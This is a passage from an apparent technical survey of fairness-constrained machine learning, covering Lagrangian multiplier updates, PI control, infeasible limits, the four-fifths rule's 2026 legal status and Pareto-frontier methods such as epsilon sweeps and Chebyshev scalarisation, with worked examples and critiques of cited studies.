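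The experiment on the Adult dataset shows how much the choice of surrogate matters. Cotter and colleagues trained linear classifiers and required the true positive rate for each of four groups (women, men, Black people and white people) to be at least 95% of the overall rate. The table gives test results for the two groups that fell short without the constraint.

| Training | Models in mixture | Error | Women's rate, relative to overall | Black people's rate, relative to overall |
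|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1 | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Surrogate for both players | 3 | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Surrogate for the model only | 3 | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

When both players used the surrogate, training overshot the 95% target, which gave an unplanned safety margin but lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. The proxy-Lagrangian kept the original error rate and met the target on the training data, but narrowly missed it on the test data.

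### Damping the multiplier

A mixture makes use of the oscillation. A developer who needs a single model has to stop it instead.

Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) explain in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* that oscillation arises because the multiplier is a running total of past violations. After a long period of violation the total is large, and it takes time to come down once the model meets the limit. In the meantime, training pushes the gap further below the limit than necessary.

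One remedy, dual restarts, resets λ to zero as soon as the model is strictly within the limit. In the lender's case, λ would return to zero after every round with C, and training would pick A for the next seven rounds. The mixture's average gap would then be 0.1775, well over the limit of 0.15. Sohrabi and colleagues add that a noisy estimate of the gap can trigger a reset by mistake.

They recommend PI control, a technique from engineering. PI stands for proportional–integral: the multiplier depends on the current violation as well as the running total. Write vₜ = G(θₜ) − ε for the violation at step t. The update is

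$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_t+\eta_\lambda v_t+\omega\,(v_t-v_{t-1})\big),$$

where ω sets the amount of damping. Suppose the violation has just fallen from 0.10 to 0.05, with η_λ = 0.1 and ω = 1. The plain update would raise λ by 0.005, because the model still breaks the limit. The PI update lowers it by 0.045, because the gap is already closing. It acts as a brake before the model reaches the limit.

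Sohrabi and colleagues compared update rules on a support vector machine, a classifier whose correct multipliers are known. They tuned each rule separately, and only their own converged to the correct values. Their rule is a PI update with an optional moving average of the violations. Momentum, which speeds up ordinary training by continuing in the direction of recent steps, can make the oscillations worse.

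An older remedy, the *augmented Lagrangian*, changes the function itself. For one constraint with violation v = G(θ) − ε, it is

$$\mathcal L_c(\theta,\lambda)=L(\theta)+\frac{1}{2c}\Big(\max(0,\lambda+cv)^2-\lambda^2\Big),\qquad c>0.$$

When λ + cv is positive, this equals L + λv + (c/2)v², which is the ordinary Lagrangian plus a quadratic penalty. When the model is far enough within the limit, the constraint doesn't affect the gradient.

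The two remedies turn out to be closely related. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, proved this, and the main step is short. Leave out the maximum with zero and define mₜ = λₜ − ωvₜ₋₁. The PI update then becomes

$$m_{t+1}=m_t+\eta_\lambda v_t,\qquad\lambda_{t+1}=m_{t+1}+\omega v_t.$$

So m follows the plain update, while the model's gradient step uses the weight m + ωv. The augmented Lagrangian with c = ω gives the same weight. The two methods produce the same sequence of models for equality constraints, and converge to the same set of solutions for limits such as G ≤ ε.

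The cosine example shows why the extra term helps. At the constrained solution x*, with the correct multiplier, the ordinary Lagrangian has a maximum, so plain updates have nothing to hold them there. The quadratic penalty adds c cos²x* to the second derivative, which makes x* a minimum when

$$c>\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon^2)^{3/2}}.$$

For ε = 0.6, c must exceed about 1.95. Ramirez and colleagues ran PI updates with a damping of 12 in these units. At all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8, training reached the correct x* within 1,000 steps, and λ reached the correct multiplier. With plain updates, training either oscillated or got stuck at an endpoint. The required damping grows as the limit approaches 1, and at ε = 0.9 it would be about 12.1, slightly more than they used.

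The augmented Lagrangian can even find B. With λ = 0 and c = 40, the penalty is 20 × 0.05² = 0.05 for A and zero for B and C. The totals are 0.15 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.16 for C, so the lender picks B. B is within the limit, so λ stays at zero and the lender keeps picking B. This gives the lender a single deterministic classifier, but its error is 0.14, compared with 0.117 for the mixture.

PI updates would not find B here. In each round the lender picks the classifier with the lowest L + λG, and B doesn't have the lowest value at any λ, so changing λ more smoothly doesn't help. The equivalence doesn't apply because it requires the model to take one gradient step per multiplier update, whereas the lender minimizes fully in each round. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian when training takes several steps between updates or uses second-order methods.

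### How sensitive is the step size?

These methods require tuning the multiplier's step size instead of the penalty weight. The step size usually needs less precise tuning because it affects how quickly training reaches the target, not what the target is.

Ramirez and colleagues tested this on the classifier with the 70% target, where none of their 20 penalty weights had come close. They used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for λ, with plain updates, and 15 met the target to within one percentage point. These 15 ranged from about 0.002 to 100, and all gave 84% accuracy. Of the five that missed, one was zero, which never changes λ, and the other four raised λ too slowly to meet the target in the 10,000 steps allowed.

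The test was easy because the dataset was small and training used all of it at every step. With small batches, λ follows a noisy estimate of the gap and fluctuates, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge. Using the absolute gap causes a worse problem, because small batches inflate its estimate. In the earlier example of a classifier with no true gap but an average batch gap of 0.14, λ would rise by an average of 0.09 per step with ε = 0.05 and a step size of 1. Constraining the signed gap separately in each direction, as the reductions approach does, avoids this bias.

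A multiplier also keeps growing if no available model can meet the limit, whatever the step size.

### Fairness constraints on reward models

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, apply the Lagrangian game to language models. Developers often train these with the help of a reward model, which scores answers according to human preferences. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. If r_w is the score of the preferred answer and r_l the score of the other, the reward model gives the human choice a probability of

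$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}},$$

and the main loss is the average of −log p.

Choi and colleagues' method, FARO, limits how much the average p may differ between demographic groups. They call the basic version demographic parity, but here a "positive" result means agreeing with the human choice, so the constraint is closer to equal accuracy across groups than to equal acceptance rates. A second version adapts equalised odds. A third, which they call counterfactual fairness, compares groups only among people who share another attribute, such as age.

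FARO compares each group with one reference group, so nine groups need eight comparisons rather than the 36 needed to compare every pair. This loosens the guarantee, because allowing each group to differ from the reference by up to 0.05 allows two groups to differ from each other by up to 0.10.

Choi and colleagues first tested FARO on predicting employment from US census data. The demographic parity gap was 0.037 without constraints, 0.026 with a post-processing method and 0.007 with FARO. Accuracy was 88.9% with FARO and 87.7% without constraints, a difference within the reported variation.

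They then trained reward models on PRISM, a set of human preferences with demographic information, starting from three small language models. On BBQ, a benchmark of questions that invite stereotyped answers, the reward models had the following bias scores for questions without enough information to answer. Lower scores are better.

| Language model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Counterfactual fairness |
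|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Accuracy on these questions changed by at most about 1.3 percentage points for Gemma and Qwen, and rose by two to four points for Phi-3. On questions that did contain the answer, the bias scores started small but moved slightly further from zero for Gemma and Qwen.

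In another test, the reward model picked the least toxic of ten generated answers. With Gemma, the toxicity of the chosen answers relative to direct generation was 0.71 for the baseline and between 0.19 and 0.46 with FARO. The improvements for Phi-3 and Qwen were much smaller, at most 0.08.

The BBQ comparison uses the original language model as its baseline, not a reward model trained on the same preferences without constraints, so some of the improvement may come from the preference data rather than the constraints.

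The theory also has weaknesses. Choi and colleagues describe their algorithm as a proxy-Lagrangian method, but it updates its multipliers using the same smooth probabilities as the model. They also incorrectly state that the gap in these probabilities is always at least as large as the gap in actual rankings. If p is 0.51 for every pair in one group and 0.49 for every pair in another, the average probabilities differ by 0.02, but the reward model ranks every pair correctly in the first group and none in the second.

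Their fairness guarantee also applies to a model whose parameters are averaged over all rounds, and the proof assumes convexity, which neural networks lack. The algorithm restarts from random parameters in every round, so averaging several good networks could produce a poor one. A random mixture of the networks would avoid this problem, as it does for A and C.

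## Where do violation thresholds come from, and what if one cannot be met?

A constrained method needs a value for the violation threshold ε before training starts, and the mathematics doesn't determine that value. Developers choose a round number, a fraction of an unconstrained model's gap, or a legal standard. Any of these can set a limit that no acceptable model meets.

### Choosing the number

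Nothing in the theory favors a round threshold such as 0.05. Researchers often try several values instead of defending one, as *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* did.

Ramirez and colleagues see an advantage in stating a limit because it is a claim about the model that others can check and dispute. Loosening the limit visibly changes the problem, whereas lowering a penalty weight loosens the requirement just as much but can pass for routine tuning.

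A relative limit is convenient when the fairness measure has no natural units. In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) limited the covariance between people's group and their distance from the decision boundary. Few people could say what covariance is acceptable, so Zafar and colleagues measured it for an unconstrained classifier and allowed a fraction of that value. A lender who allowed half of A's gap would set ε = 0.10. But a fraction doesn't indicate whether the remaining gap is acceptable, and the same fraction gives a looser limit to a lender whose unconstrained classifier is more unequal.

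### The four-fifths rule

The best-known legal threshold comes from US employment law. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The rule covers race, sex and ethnic groups in hiring and similar employment decisions, not loans, but fairness researchers often use it in other settings.

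The rule limits a ratio, not a difference. If r₁ is the higher rate and r₀ the lower one, then

$$\frac{r_0}{r_1}\ge 0.8\qquad\text{means}\qquad r_1-r_0\le 0.2\,r_1,$$

so the largest permitted difference depends on how many people the employer selects.

| Higher selection rate | Lowest rate that passes | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| 25% | 20% | 5 points |
| 10% | 8% | 2 points |

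A limit of ε = 0.05 is therefore stricter than the four-fifths rule when the higher rate is above 25% and looser when it is below. Classifier A, with rates of 60% and 40%, has a ratio of 0.67 and would fail the four-fifths rule, while C, with 51% and 49%, would pass. Whether B passes depends on its rates as well as its gap of 0.12. It would just pass with rates of 60% and 48% but fail with 56% and 44%.

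The ratio also depends on which decision one counts. If an employer accepts 96% of one group and 92% of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.96. The rejection rates are 4% and 8%, so their ratio is 0.5, although the difference is four percentage points in both cases.

Constrained training can still handle the rule if it is written as 0.8r₁ − r₀ ≤ 0. When a lender chooses between classifiers at random, the ratio of the overall rates is generally not the average of the classifiers' ratios, but 0.8r₁ − r₀ does average because it is linear in the two rates. Using A about 51% of the time and C otherwise gives rates of about 55.6% and 44.4%, which just pass, with an error of about 0.13.

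### The rule's legal standing in late 2026

The four-fifths rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), enforces Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (May 2023) discussed how to assess adverse impact in selection tools that use AI.

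The federal government has since turned against the guidelines. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Justice Department said the EEOC's guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. The law firm NT Lakis reports that this change took effect on 31 July.

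The EEOC has also moved to withdraw the guidelines. In July, National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) said the final decision was planned for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027, but warned that such dates often slip. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal then went to the White House for review. According to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, the agency voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. The rule stays in the EEOC's regulations until the change takes effect, which is planned for January 2027.

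Unequal selection rates can still be unlawful once the rule is withdrawn, because Title VII itself allows claims over disparate impact, meaning a practice that disadvantages a group whatever the employer intended. If a plaintiff shows such an impact, the employer must prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the June opinion doesn't have the force of law. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue. The 0.8 threshold therefore remains a useful warning sign for employers, though meeting it never guaranteed legality and it is losing its official backing.

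### When no model meets the limits

A classifier that accepts everybody has zero gap across groups on all three common measures: acceptance rate, true positive rate and false positive rate. If this classifier is available, a limit on any of these gaps can be met, even at ε = 0. It is usually available, because a logistic regression or a neural network can learn to ignore its inputs.

The loss of accuracy can be very large. In the earlier example, where repayment probabilities are spread over a range in each group, 52% of applicants would repay, so accepting everybody gives an error of 0.48. The best rule with equal acceptance rates has an error of about 0.30.

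A problem becomes infeasible only when something, such as an accuracy requirement, rules out these constant classifiers. Suppose the lender wants a gap of at most 0.05 and an error of at most 0.12. A's gap is too large, and B and C make too many errors. A lottery doesn't help either. Drawing A two times in three and C otherwise gives an error of exactly 0.12 but a gap of 0.14.

Requirements can also conflict with each other even when there is no limit on the error. If 52% of applicants would repay a loan and the lender wants to accept at least 80% of them in each group, it must accept at least 41.6% of all applicants. If it has only enough money to lend to 30%, it can't do this even with a perfect predictor.

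The third cause is a restricted set of models. None of A, B and C meets ε = 0.01, and because all three favour the same group, no mixture of them has a gap below C's 0.02. Adding a classifier that accepts everybody would make the limit feasible, since choosing it at random half the time and C otherwise gives a gap of 0.01. However, if 48% of applicants default, the error rises to 0.32.

Fair versions of principal component analysis (PCA) have a similar difficulty. PCA compresses each person's data into r numbers while losing as little information as possible, and the fair versions try to keep any group from losing much more than it has to. Kamani, Haddadpour and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Fair Principal Component Analysis*, report that earlier methods could guarantee their fairness target only by keeping more than r numbers. With k groups, the first method needed k − 1 extra numbers.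 A later one needed

$$\Big\lfloor\sqrt{2k+\tfrac14}-\tfrac32\Big\rfloor,$$

which for nine groups means two extra numbers instead of eight. Enlarging the set of models can thus be a remedy, if the developer can afford a larger model.

### Demographic parity together with equalised odds

Some combinations of fairness measures can be satisfied only by useless classifiers. Chai and colleagues prove that if the groups have different shares of positive outcomes, the best classifier satisfying both demographic parity and equalised odds is exactly as accurate as one that predicts the same outcome for everyone.

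The proof needs only a few lines. Let b₁ and b₀ be the shares of positive outcomes in the two groups. Under equalised odds, both groups have the same true positive rate t and the same false positive rate f. A group with a share b of positive outcomes then has an acceptance rate of

$$bt+(1-b)f=f+b\,(t-f).$$

Demographic parity requires the two acceptance rates to match, so

$$(b_1-b_0)(t-f)=0.$$

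Since b₁ and b₀ differ, t must equal f. The classifier accepts people who would repay exactly as often as people who would default, so its decisions carry no information about repayment. If p is the overall share of positive outcomes, its accuracy is

$$pt+(1-p)(1-t).$$

This is linear in t, so it is highest at t = 0 or t = 1, where the classifier treats everybody the same.

In the example above, 60% of group 1, 40% of group 0 and 52% of people overall would repay. No classifier that satisfies both measures can be more than 52% accurate, however good its data.

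Allowing a small demographic parity gap helps only somewhat. If equalised odds still holds exactly, the gap equals the difference in repayment rates between the groups (b₁ − b₀) times the difference between the true and false positive rates (t − f). With ε = 0.05 and b₁ − b₀ = 0.20, t can exceed f by at most 0.25. The highest possible accuracy is then 64%, reached by accepting everybody who would repay and three quarters of those who would default. No network or training method can satisfy both fairness requirements and reach 70% accuracy.

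Chai and colleagues therefore suggest judging a method by how close it comes to the best achievable combination, instead of expecting both gaps to be small. They find that combination by minimising the demographic parity gap subject to a limit on the equalised odds gap and a minimum accuracy.

### What the developer sees during training

If every available model breaks the limit, the multiplier rises at every step and never converges. Suppose the lender with three classifiers plays the Lagrangian game again, with ε = 0.01 and a step size of 1.

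| Round | λ | Classifier | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.19 | A | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.38 | C | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.39 | C | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 10.35 | C | 0.01 |

From the third round on, the lender gets C each time and λ grows by 0.01. The final model violates its limit, and more training won't change that. Capping λ, as the reductions approach does, stops it from growing, but the model still violates the limit.

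The multiplier can rise even when the problem is feasible, either because its step size is too small or because training fails to find a feasible model. If the gap is still falling, longer training may be enough. If it has levelled off above ε, the developer can train once on the gap alone to see how small it gets. The developer can also check, without any training, whether a constant classifier meets every limit. If one does, the problem is feasible.

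When a constant classifier is available, a strict limit may instead push training towards it. As λ grows, the penalty dominates and the network starts giving everybody nearly the same score, which makes the recorded gap very small. This collapse shows up as an acceptance rate near 0% or 100% and an accuracy close to the share of the more common outcome. The method may still have worked, because a nearly constant model may be the best one within the limit.

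### Loosening the limit according to its price

Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, proposed letting training loosen the limits. With one constraint, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta,\;u\ge0}\ L(\theta)+h(u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad G(\theta)\le\varepsilon+u.$$

Here u is the amount of loosening and h(u) is the penalty the developer assigns to it. The penalty rises faster as u grows, and a common choice is h(u) = cu².

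Loosening the limit by a further small amount δ lowers the main loss by about λδ, because the multiplier is the price of the limit. It also raises the cost by about h′(u)δ. The solution balances the two:

$$h'(u)=\lambda,\qquad\text{or}\qquad u=\frac{\lambda}{2c}\ \text{ when }h(u)=cu^2.$$

When the lender moves from A to C by mixing the two, the error rises by 0.06 in total and the gap falls by 0.18, so each unit of gap removed adds λ = 1/3 units of error. With ε = 0.01 and c = 5, the limit is loosened by u, about 0.033, to about 0.043, and the mixture that meets it has an error of about 0.152. With c = 50, the formula would give u = 0.003, which is too little for any mixture to meet the limit. Training then loosens the limit by 0.01, the smallest amount that works, and selects C. The multiplier stops at 2 × 50 × 0.01 = 1 instead of growing without bound.

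If the penalty for loosening is the same for each limit, a limit whose final Lagrange multiplier is four times as large as another's gets four times as much loosening. The developer doesn't have to know in advance which limit will have the largest multiplier.

But the developer does have to choose c, which brings back part of the difficulty of choosing a penalty weight. For any given model, the cheapest u is just the amount by which the gap exceeds ε, so the whole problem is the same as minimising

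$$L(\theta)+c\,\max\big(0,\ G(\theta)-\varepsilon\big)^2.$$

Unlike an ordinary fairness penalty, this one is zero within the limit. Ramirez and colleagues criticize fixed penalties but exempt classical penalties on violations. The developer can also report the original limit alongside the loosened one, so others can see the concession. But if a law or contract sets the limit, the developer has no right to loosen it.

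### Protecting accuracy instead

A developer who cares most about accuracy can swap the two objectives:

$$\min_\theta\ G(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta)\le\delta.$$

This problem is feasible whenever δ is at least the loss of a model the developer already has. If the lender allows an error of 0.14, the solution is model B, with a gap of 0.12. If it may choose models by lottery, using A one time in three and C otherwise gives the same error and a gap of 0.08. But nobody knows before training how large the remaining gap will be.

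Zafar and colleagues also proposed this version, setting δ to (1 + γ) times the loss of the unconstrained classifier, so γ = 0.05 allows the loss to rise by 5%. A business may find an acceptable increase in loss easier to specify than an acceptable covariance.

*Yielding Fairness* (Tavory, Bar and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a platform that blocks risky payments. It counts an objection when the platform blocks a payment that another accepted rule would have let through on the same budget. One version of the problem minimises the weighted total of objections while requiring the platform to still prevent a set share of the fraud losses it prevented before. In tests on public data, the preferred method reduced the blocking of all contested cases by the same factor and blocked uncontested ones instead. It removed about 48% of objections and kept 94.6% of the loss prevention on average.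 Despite that average, both operating targets held in only 57 of 240 tests on held-out data.

### VFair: a limit without a number

*Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VFair, a method that protects accuracy without setting δ or knowing anyone's group during training. "Rawlsian" fairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, here means small differences between groups in how well the model serves them, for example in accuracy.

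If everybody had the same loss, every possible group would have the same average loss. VFair therefore tries to reduce the spread of individual losses. Write ℓᵢ for person i's loss, L for the average and σ for the standard deviation. The problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \sigma(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta)\le\delta.$$

Wang and colleagues prove that the largest difference between groups is at most a constant times σ, the standard deviation of the loss. The bound is looser for small groups. If a group makes up a tenth of the data, its average loss can be as much as three standard deviations from the overall average.

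The limit on L is necessary because a useless model can have zero spread. If the correct answers are 0 or 1, a model that always predicts 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 for everybody.

For "harmless" fairness, δ should be the lowest average loss any model can reach. Nobody knows that value before training. The usual Lagrangian method would need an estimate of it and would also have to adjust a multiplier. Too low an estimate would make the problem infeasible, and too high a one would permit unnecessary harm. VFair avoids the choice by taking steps

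$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\big(\lambda\nabla L+\nabla\sigma\big)$$

and recalculating λ as training proceeds. Here λ multiplies the main loss, not the fairness term. Two conditions determine how large it must be.

Reducing the spread must not get in the way of reducing the average loss. The combined step should therefore move along ∇L at least as far as ∇L alone would, which requires

$$\lambda\ \ge\ \lambda_1=1-\frac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla\sigma}{\|\nabla L\|^2}.$$

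Suppose ∇L = (1, 0) and ∇σ = (−2, 1), so the two gradients conflict. Then λ₁ = 3, and the combined gradient is (3, 0) + (−2, 1) = (1, 1). This equals ∇L plus (0, 1), the part of ∇σ perpendicular to ∇L. If the gradients agree strongly, λ₁ can be negative, and VFair then sets it to zero.

The other condition concerns individual people. Wang and colleagues show that the combined gradient is an average of the individual gradients, with person i weighted by

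$$w_i=\lambda+\frac{\ell_i-L}{\sigma}.$$

People with above-average losses get more weight. If λ is small, people with very low losses get negative weights, so training tries to make its predictions for them worse. Since losses are never negative, no weight is negative if

$$\lambda\ \ge\ \lambda_2=\frac{L}{\sigma}.$$

At λ = λ₂ the weight simplifies to ℓᵢ/σ, so someone with a loss of 1.0 counts ten times as much as someone with a loss of 0.1. Any λ at least as large as both λ₁ and λ₂ satisfies both conditions.

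VFair needs no threshold δ because it treats the limit on the average loss L as met when ∇L is zero. This is weaker than a real limit because the gradient is also zero at a poor local minimum, and the guarantee about each step is exact only for very small steps. "Harmless" therefore means that training keeps pushing the average loss down, not that the final model has the lowest possible loss.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, VFair significantly improved fairness in regression, where the model predicts a number, but usually not in classification. They attribute this to accuracy changing in discrete jumps. In regression, a small change in a prediction changes the person's error, so evening out the losses can directly narrow the differences between groups. In classification, raising a correctly accepted applicant's predicted probability from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers that person's cross-entropy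 from 0.51 to 0.11 but doesn't change the decision. The spread of losses can therefore shrink a lot while every group's accuracy stays the same.

VFair is also unsuitable for a lender who wants demographic parity, because a perfect predictor has no spread in its losses but would still have a demographic parity gap of 0.20 on the Adult dataset. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that testing methods of this kind on other group fairness measures is usually not meaningful.

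## How can the whole frontier be found?

A developer who cannot choose a weight or a limit in advance can train a range of models and choose among them afterwards. The simplest way is to train one model for each point on the frontier, changing the limit or weight between runs. Other methods use the gradients of several objectives at once, or train a single network that covers every weighting of accuracy against fairness.

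### Sweeping the limit

An ε sweep solves the constrained problem once for each of several limits on the violation. With limits of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, the lender gets models C, C, B and A. Since every Pareto-optimal model is the solution for some limit, a sweep can also find models in a dent in the frontier.

The sweep can still skip a model if the limits are too far apart. B is the solution only for limits from 0.12 to just under 0.20, so a lender who tried 0.10 and 0.20 would miss it. With a short list of models, it is better to set each limit just below the gap of the last model found. Without any limit, the lender gets A. Requiring a gap below 0.20 gives B, and requiring one below 0.12 gives C. No model has a gap below 0.02, so the sweep stops after finding each Pareto-optimal model once. A neural network can have a continuous range of gaps, so the developer has to settle for a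 grid of limits.

When classifiers tie for the lowest error within the limit, the solution can be a dominated one. With a limit of 0.30 on the gap, a classifier with an error of 0.10 and a gap of 0.25 is as good a solution as A, although A has the same error and a smaller gap. The developer can avoid this by choosing the tied classifier with the smallest gap.

The guarantee also requires an exact solution for every limit. Liu and Vicente (2020), in *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, ran a sweep with logistic regression, using the covariance limit of Zafar and colleagues. They minimised the loss alone to get an upper bound for the limit, then spaced their limits evenly between zero and that bound, with 1,500 on synthetic data and 100 on real data. Although this problem is convex, which is the easy case, 70–80% of the resulting models were dominated. Exact solutions for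 different limits cannot dominate one another on the training data if each limit actually restricts the model. So either the solver stopped before reaching exact solutions, or the models were compared on other data, where their order changed. With a non-convex measure of equal opportunity, the sweep produced no reasonable trade-offs.

### Taking the largest objective instead of the sum

Chebyshev scalarisation keeps the weights but replaces the sum with the largest term:

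$$\min_\theta\ \max\big\{(1-w)\,\tilde L(\theta),\ w\,\tilde G(\theta)\big\},\qquad 0<w<1.$$

Here L̃ and G̃ are the error and the gap, each rescaled to run from 0, the best available value, to 1. As before, (L̃, G̃) is (0, 1) for A, (0.67, 0.56) for B and (1, 0) for C.

| Weight on the gap, w | A | B | C | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.70 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | B |
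| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.30 | C |

B wins for every w between 0.40 and about 0.64.

In the drawing with the sliding line, models with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line, while models with equal Chebyshev scores lie on the top and right sides of a rectangle. The rectangle's bottom-left corner is the ideal point, where both rescaled objectives are zero, and w sets its proportions. Minimising the Chebyshev score means growing the rectangle until it touches a model. Its top-right corner can reach into a dent that a straight line would pass over.

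We can reach a particular Pareto-optimal model by choosing w so that the corner lands exactly on it. For B, this means w = 0.545, which makes the two weighted terms equal. A model with a lower score would need both a lower error and a lower gap than B, which is impossible because B is Pareto-optimal. The same argument works for every Pareto-optimal model between the two ends of the frontier.

In the cosine example, where a fixed penalty could reach only the two endpoints, equal weights mean minimising the larger of the loss, cos x, and the gap, sin x. The minimum is where the two curves cross, at x = π/4, and both are about 0.71 there. Other weights move the crossing to other values of x. Gradient descent finds the crossing from any starting point between the endpoints. It lowers whichever term is larger, which is the loss to the left of the crossing and the gap to the right, and this moves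 x towards the crossing.

The drawback is that the smaller term doesn't affect the score. Suppose the lender gets another classifier, D, with an error of 0.14 and a gap of 0.13. B dominates D because it has the same error and a smaller gap. With equal weights, however, both score 0.33. That is their weighted error, which is larger than their weighted gaps of 0.28 and 0.31. D is only weakly Pareto-optimal, but training may return it instead of B.

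Bian, Wang and colleagues avoid this in *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) with a second step that Steuer and Choo published in 1983. Among the models tied for the lowest score, they choose the one with the smallest sum of the two objectives. A dominated model always has a larger sum than the model that dominates it, so this step removes D. Singh and colleagues also work in two stages, first training a small network to recognise weakly Pareto-optimal points from the objectives' gradients, then filtering out the dominated ones.

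The Chebyshev approach of Wei and Niethammer uses two weights that sum to one, but it does not restrict the sum of the objectives. Singh and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they object that the approach assumes the objectives sum to a constant.

### 1,500 networks per task

Wei and Niethammer tested Chebyshev scalarisation with neural networks on three tasks: predicting income on the Adult dataset with sex as the protected attribute, predicting income on Adult with race as the protected attribute, and predicting whether offenders will reoffend, again with race. They measured fairness by estimating the causal effect of group membership on the predicted probability, giving most weight to people whose other features could plausibly belong to either group. During training, they applied the same measure to the network's last hidden layer or, in a variant, to all its hidden layers.

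For each task they trained 1,500 networks, one for each combination of 15 weights and 100 random splits of the data into equal training and test sets. Each network took about half an hour to train, so one task needed about 750 hours of computing, spread over many machines. They then discarded every dominated network. For comparison, they trained another 1,500 networks per task with adversarial debiasing as the penalty.

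| Task | Chebyshev, last hidden layer | Chebyshev, all hidden layers | Adversarial penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 44 | 27 | 13 |
| Income, race | 33 | 27 | 9 |
| Reoffending, race | 89 | 53 | 27 |

The table shows how many networks remained. On every task, Chebyshev scalarisation with the last hidden layer left more than three times as many networks as the adversarial penalty did.

This is weak evidence that Chebyshev scalarisation beats a weighted sum. The baseline also used a different objective, so the difference may come from the fairness term. The adversarial networks never trained on the causal measure that Wei and Niethammer used for the count. They also trained much less. On Adult, the adversarial classifier took about 230 gradient steps, compared with nearly 8,000 for the Chebyshev networks.

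The count is also a poor measure of quality, because it compares each method's networks only with one another. A method that found a single classifier dominating A, B and C would have a lower count, one, than a method that found those three. Because the networks were evaluated on 100 different test sets, some probably remained only because their test set was easy.

Wei and Niethammer found that Chebyshev scalarisation often produced dominated networks, which they attribute mainly to inexact training. Many different scalarisation weights also gave nearly identical networks, so 15 weights gave fewer than 15 distinct trade-offs. Adapting these weights during training might spread the networks out, but it would also keep changing the training objective.

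### The same objectives with a plain sum

Bian and colleagues compared Chebyshev scalarisation with a weighted sum of the same two objectives. They study policies that choose an action for each person, such as whether to admit someone to a training programme. Under one of their definitions, a policy has no *action gap* if people with the same features have the same chance of admission regardless of group, and no *outcome gap* if they also benefit equally. The method finds the Pareto-optimal policies for these two gaps, then picks the one with the highest average return for the decision-maker.

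They illustrate the need for Chebyshev scalarisation with three policies.

| Policy | Action gap | Outcome gap | Chebyshev score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Policy 2 lies above the straight line from policy 1 to policy 3, which has an outcome gap of 0.62 at policy 2's action gap. No weighted sum therefore selects policy 2, but the Chebyshev score does. These numbers are a valid example of a dent in the frontier, but they do not follow from the artificial population that Bian and colleagues describe. In that population, policy 3 would have an outcome gap of 0.90, so policy 1 would dominate policy 3 and the dent would disappear.

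On real data, the comparison used ten weights for each method.

| Data | Method | Average return | Action gap | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian motor insurance | Chebyshev | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Belgian motor insurance | Weighted sum | −10.17 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| Entrepreneurship training | Chebyshev | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Entrepreneurship training | Weighted sum | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

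On the insurance data, which cover 18,276 customers with simulated premiums, neither method dominates, though the Chebyshev policy has a much smaller outcome gap and only a slightly larger action gap. On the training programme data, which cover 335 students, the Chebyshev policy was better on both gaps for the same return. Under a second, causal definition of fairness, the two methods gave almost the same result on the training programme data (action gaps of 0.09 and 0.10, and equal outcome gaps). These results compare only the final policy from each method, not whole frontiers, so they don't establish that either dataset's frontier has a dent.

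The method also gives fairness strict priority over the return. If some policy has no gap of either kind, it dominates every policy that has a gap, and the method selects it however low its return is.

### Following several gradients

Chebyshev scalarisation and the ε sweep both turn two objectives into one problem at a time. A multi-gradient method works with the gradients of both objectives. At each step it looks for a direction that improves both:

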